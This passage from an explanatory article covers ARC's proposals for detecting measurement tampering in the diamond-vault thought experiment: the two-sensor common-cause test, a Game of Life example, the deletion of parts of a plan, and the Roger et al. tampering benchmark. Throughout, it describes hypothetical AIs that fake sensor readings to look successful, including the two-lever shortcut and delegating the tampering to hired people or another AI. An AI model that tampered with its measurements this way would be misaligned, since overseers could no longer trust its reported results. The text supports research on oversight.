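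People must also be able to judge the cases they inspect. They could probably approve a new drill-proof door, but the nanobot battle might be as hard to assess as sophisticated tampering.

### Where the causes of two readings meet

ARC didn't think the problem could be fixed with only one sensor. The usual reason for a good reading includes everything that led to it, from the absence of robbers to the light entering the camera, and nothing singles out the diamond's safety. ARC therefore added a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Both readings are good because the diamond is safe, whether the day was quiet or a defence succeeded. If someone tampers with the sensors, each reading is good because of what they did to that sensor. So people could try to define "the diamond is safe" as the point where the usual causes of the two readings meet.

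In an example that Xu gave Filan, the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it 25 percent of the time, but both detect it 50 percent of the time, and the diamond explains the difference. Each sensor also makes occasional errors, and tampering amounts to causing both errors at once. Double errors are so rare in training that a sub-explanation can leave them out, but it then can't explain why both readings are good after tampering.

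The Alignment Research Center's repair adds a condition to the vault algorithm:

1. Consider the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the training cases in which both readings are good.
2. Keep only those that also explain, on the new input, why the camera reading is good and, separately, why the plate reading is good.
3. Find the one that explains the least of why both readings are good together. If it leaves this unexplained, flag the input.

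The original algorithm could ignore the link from defence to the diamond's safety, because that link explains almost nothing in training. With the new condition, ignoring it would leave the camera reading unexplained. The table shows the result in each case.

| What happened | Links the sub-explanation keeps | Links it can drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | No theft → safe; safe → camera; safe → plate; safe → both together | Defence → safe; all tampering links | Passes |
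| A defence stopped the thief | The same four, plus defence → safe | All tampering links | Passes |
| Someone tampered with the sensors | The same four, plus tampering → camera and tampering → plate | Tampering → both together; defence → safe | Flagged |

Xu illustrated the benefit of the two-sensor test with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. An AI optimizing for two good readings at the lowest cost will pull the last two levers for two dollars. A simple anomaly detector would reject this tampering, but it would also reject the wall if the AI had never built one before. The two-sensor test should reject the tampering and allow the wall.

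ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to Conway's grid of cells. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the paper's example, two sensors, A and B, are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If the sensors fired independently, B would fire 100 steps after A on only 0.0001 percent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. The explanation is that gliders sometimes form in the random starting pattern and travel from A to B without hitting anything.

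Now suppose a glider gun forms, which is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. These gliders travel from A to B as usual, but a simple detector flags them because they didn't form at the start. Under the two-sensor test, an explanation of why B fires has to include a glider that passes A and meets no debris. An explanation of training has to include the rule that such a glider reaches B. Together, the two explanations also explain why both sensors fire, so the test should accept the glider.

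ARC expects the test to reject a case in which one glider passes A and a different one passes B. ARC hopes the test will accept a case in which a glider reaches B only because some machinery clears the way, since this is similar to an AI defending the diamond.

### Doubts about the two-sensor test

The test relies on an explanation that accounts for each good reading but not for both together, which Xu admitted sounds absurd. ARC's idea is that an explanation doesn't automatically include every logical consequence of its parts, so it can leave out the link from tampering to both readings together. It is also unclear what a correlation between two sensors means on a single input. ARC thinks it can make sense of this for cumulant propagation, but doesn't know whether it can for explanations in general. ARC had mostly set the repair aside by the end of 2022 and wasn't sure it would work.

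Filan also pointed out that tampered readings do have a common cause, the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the action affects each sensor, because wanting a result doesn't make it happen. But he found this part of the problem confusing.

Two sensors may also pick out the wrong thing. If a fake diamond looks right and weighs the right amount, the common cause of both readings may be "an object like this is on the plate", which is true of the fake too. ARC expects people to use many more observations in practice. To identify a strawberry, for example, they could look for the common cause of its shape, colour, stem, seeds and flavour. ARC wants the resulting definition to hold even if an AI has to fight a military campaign to deliver the last surviving strawberry.

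An AI may also do good in ways that affect the sensors. Filan asked whether a detector would flag the change in the readings if an AI made electronics more reliable or kept the people who watch the cameras healthy. Xu suggested that people could gradually upgrade the sensors themselves. They might add a sixth camera, use the first five to check that everyone is still safe, and then collect new trusted examples with all six. If they replaced every camera at once, they could lose the ability to check. He wasn't sure how people could safely ask an AI to design a better camera.

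### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes a later repair that researchers discussed at ARC while he was there, and he thinks the two-sensor test was its precursor. The repair relies on tampering being fragile. As ARC had noted in 2022, tampered readings fit together because someone designed them to. If the AI carries out only part of the tampering plan, the readings may no longer fit together.

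Suppose we remove half the steps from an honest plan to protect the diamond. The AI may leave the door unlocked and the robber may take the diamond, but the camera readings would still be consistent because they would all show an empty vault. If we instead remove half the steps from a plan to fake the pictures, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. The proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if the AI took only some of the planned actions, and to flag the plan if any subset gives contradictory readings.

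If the AI pulls only one or two of the three wall levers, there is no wall, the robber takes the diamond, and both sensors report that it is gone. But if it pulls only the fourth lever, one sensor reports a diamond and the other doesn't. The test uses this difference instead of comparing the plan with past examples, so it can accept the wall even if nobody has ever built one.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a small-scale version of this in its data for testing detectors. Short Python programs represent the vault as a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber change the list, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond".

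In one honest program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber takes the last item, which is now the glass, so the diamond stays. If we delete the protector's step, the robber gets the diamond and all three measurements are negative. In a dishonest program, the protector inserts a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive. If we delete any one of the protector's three steps, one measurement becomes negative and the other two stay positive.

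Roger and colleagues' data includes tampering that only partly succeeded, although they didn't delete steps in this way. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40 percent of the untrusted examples, all measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10 percent, all are positive but the diamond is gone, and in 15 percent, the measurements disagree. Detectors have to separate real successes from fake ones, so flagging examples that differ from the trusted ones isn't enough.

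One of the team's methods trains a small classifier on the model's last layer to tell trusted examples from those with contradictory measurements. The classifier can sometimes detect fully successful tampering even though it never trains on examples of it, which is some evidence that partial and complete tampering look similar inside a model. The team's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

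### Objections to the second repair

The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion. Matolcsi raises this objection himself but isn't very worried, because he expects an efficient search to work. Random selections would often be enough. If a plan has one step for faking each of two cameras, and we toss a coin to keep or drop each step, about half the selections will keep exactly one fake. The chance of missing the tampering in 20 tries is about one in a million. If the AI fakes each picture in ten independent ways, only about one selection in 500 will give contradictory pictures, so the search will take longer but is still feasible.

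Delegation is a bigger problem, because an AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras or build another AI to do it. If we remove some of the steps needed to hire them, they either do the whole job or never start, so the pictures don't contradict each other. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC might reply that we could instead remove parts of the explanation. The explanation would include one statement that the hired people will fake the first camera and another that they will fake the second, and dropping either one would reveal a contradiction between the pictures.

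Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence relies on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still be coherent if that fact were removed. The explanation might also consist only of the claim that the hired people will do whatever the AI asked, in which case there would be no separate statement about each camera to remove.

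ARC has argued that researchers shouldn't give up on an approach too early because of examples that involve delegation. They could deal with delegation separately, by watching for signs of it. But they would have to tell harmful delegation from ordinary delegation, since an honest AI might also hire guards.

The repair can also flag an honest AI when a robber tries to tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and stops the robber from hacking any of ten cameras. If we remove the steps that protect the diamond and five of the cameras, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the pictures from those five, while the other five show an empty vault. The test then flags the AI because the cameras contradict each other. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The evaluation by Roger and colleagues avoids some similar mixed cases by leaving out examples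 where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even if it were not.

Matolcsi also sees little connection between this repair and ARC's work on explanations. If an AI wrote its plans in English, people could delete sentences and ask the predictor what would happen. If it wrote them in a code nobody could read, people could delete parts of the code or add noise to the model's activations and look for contradictions. He supports such experiments but thinks they don't need a theory of explanation. A good theory might show which parts to remove, especially when the AI delegates, but as far as he knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a version based on removing parts of explanations might make more sense than the one he criticises.
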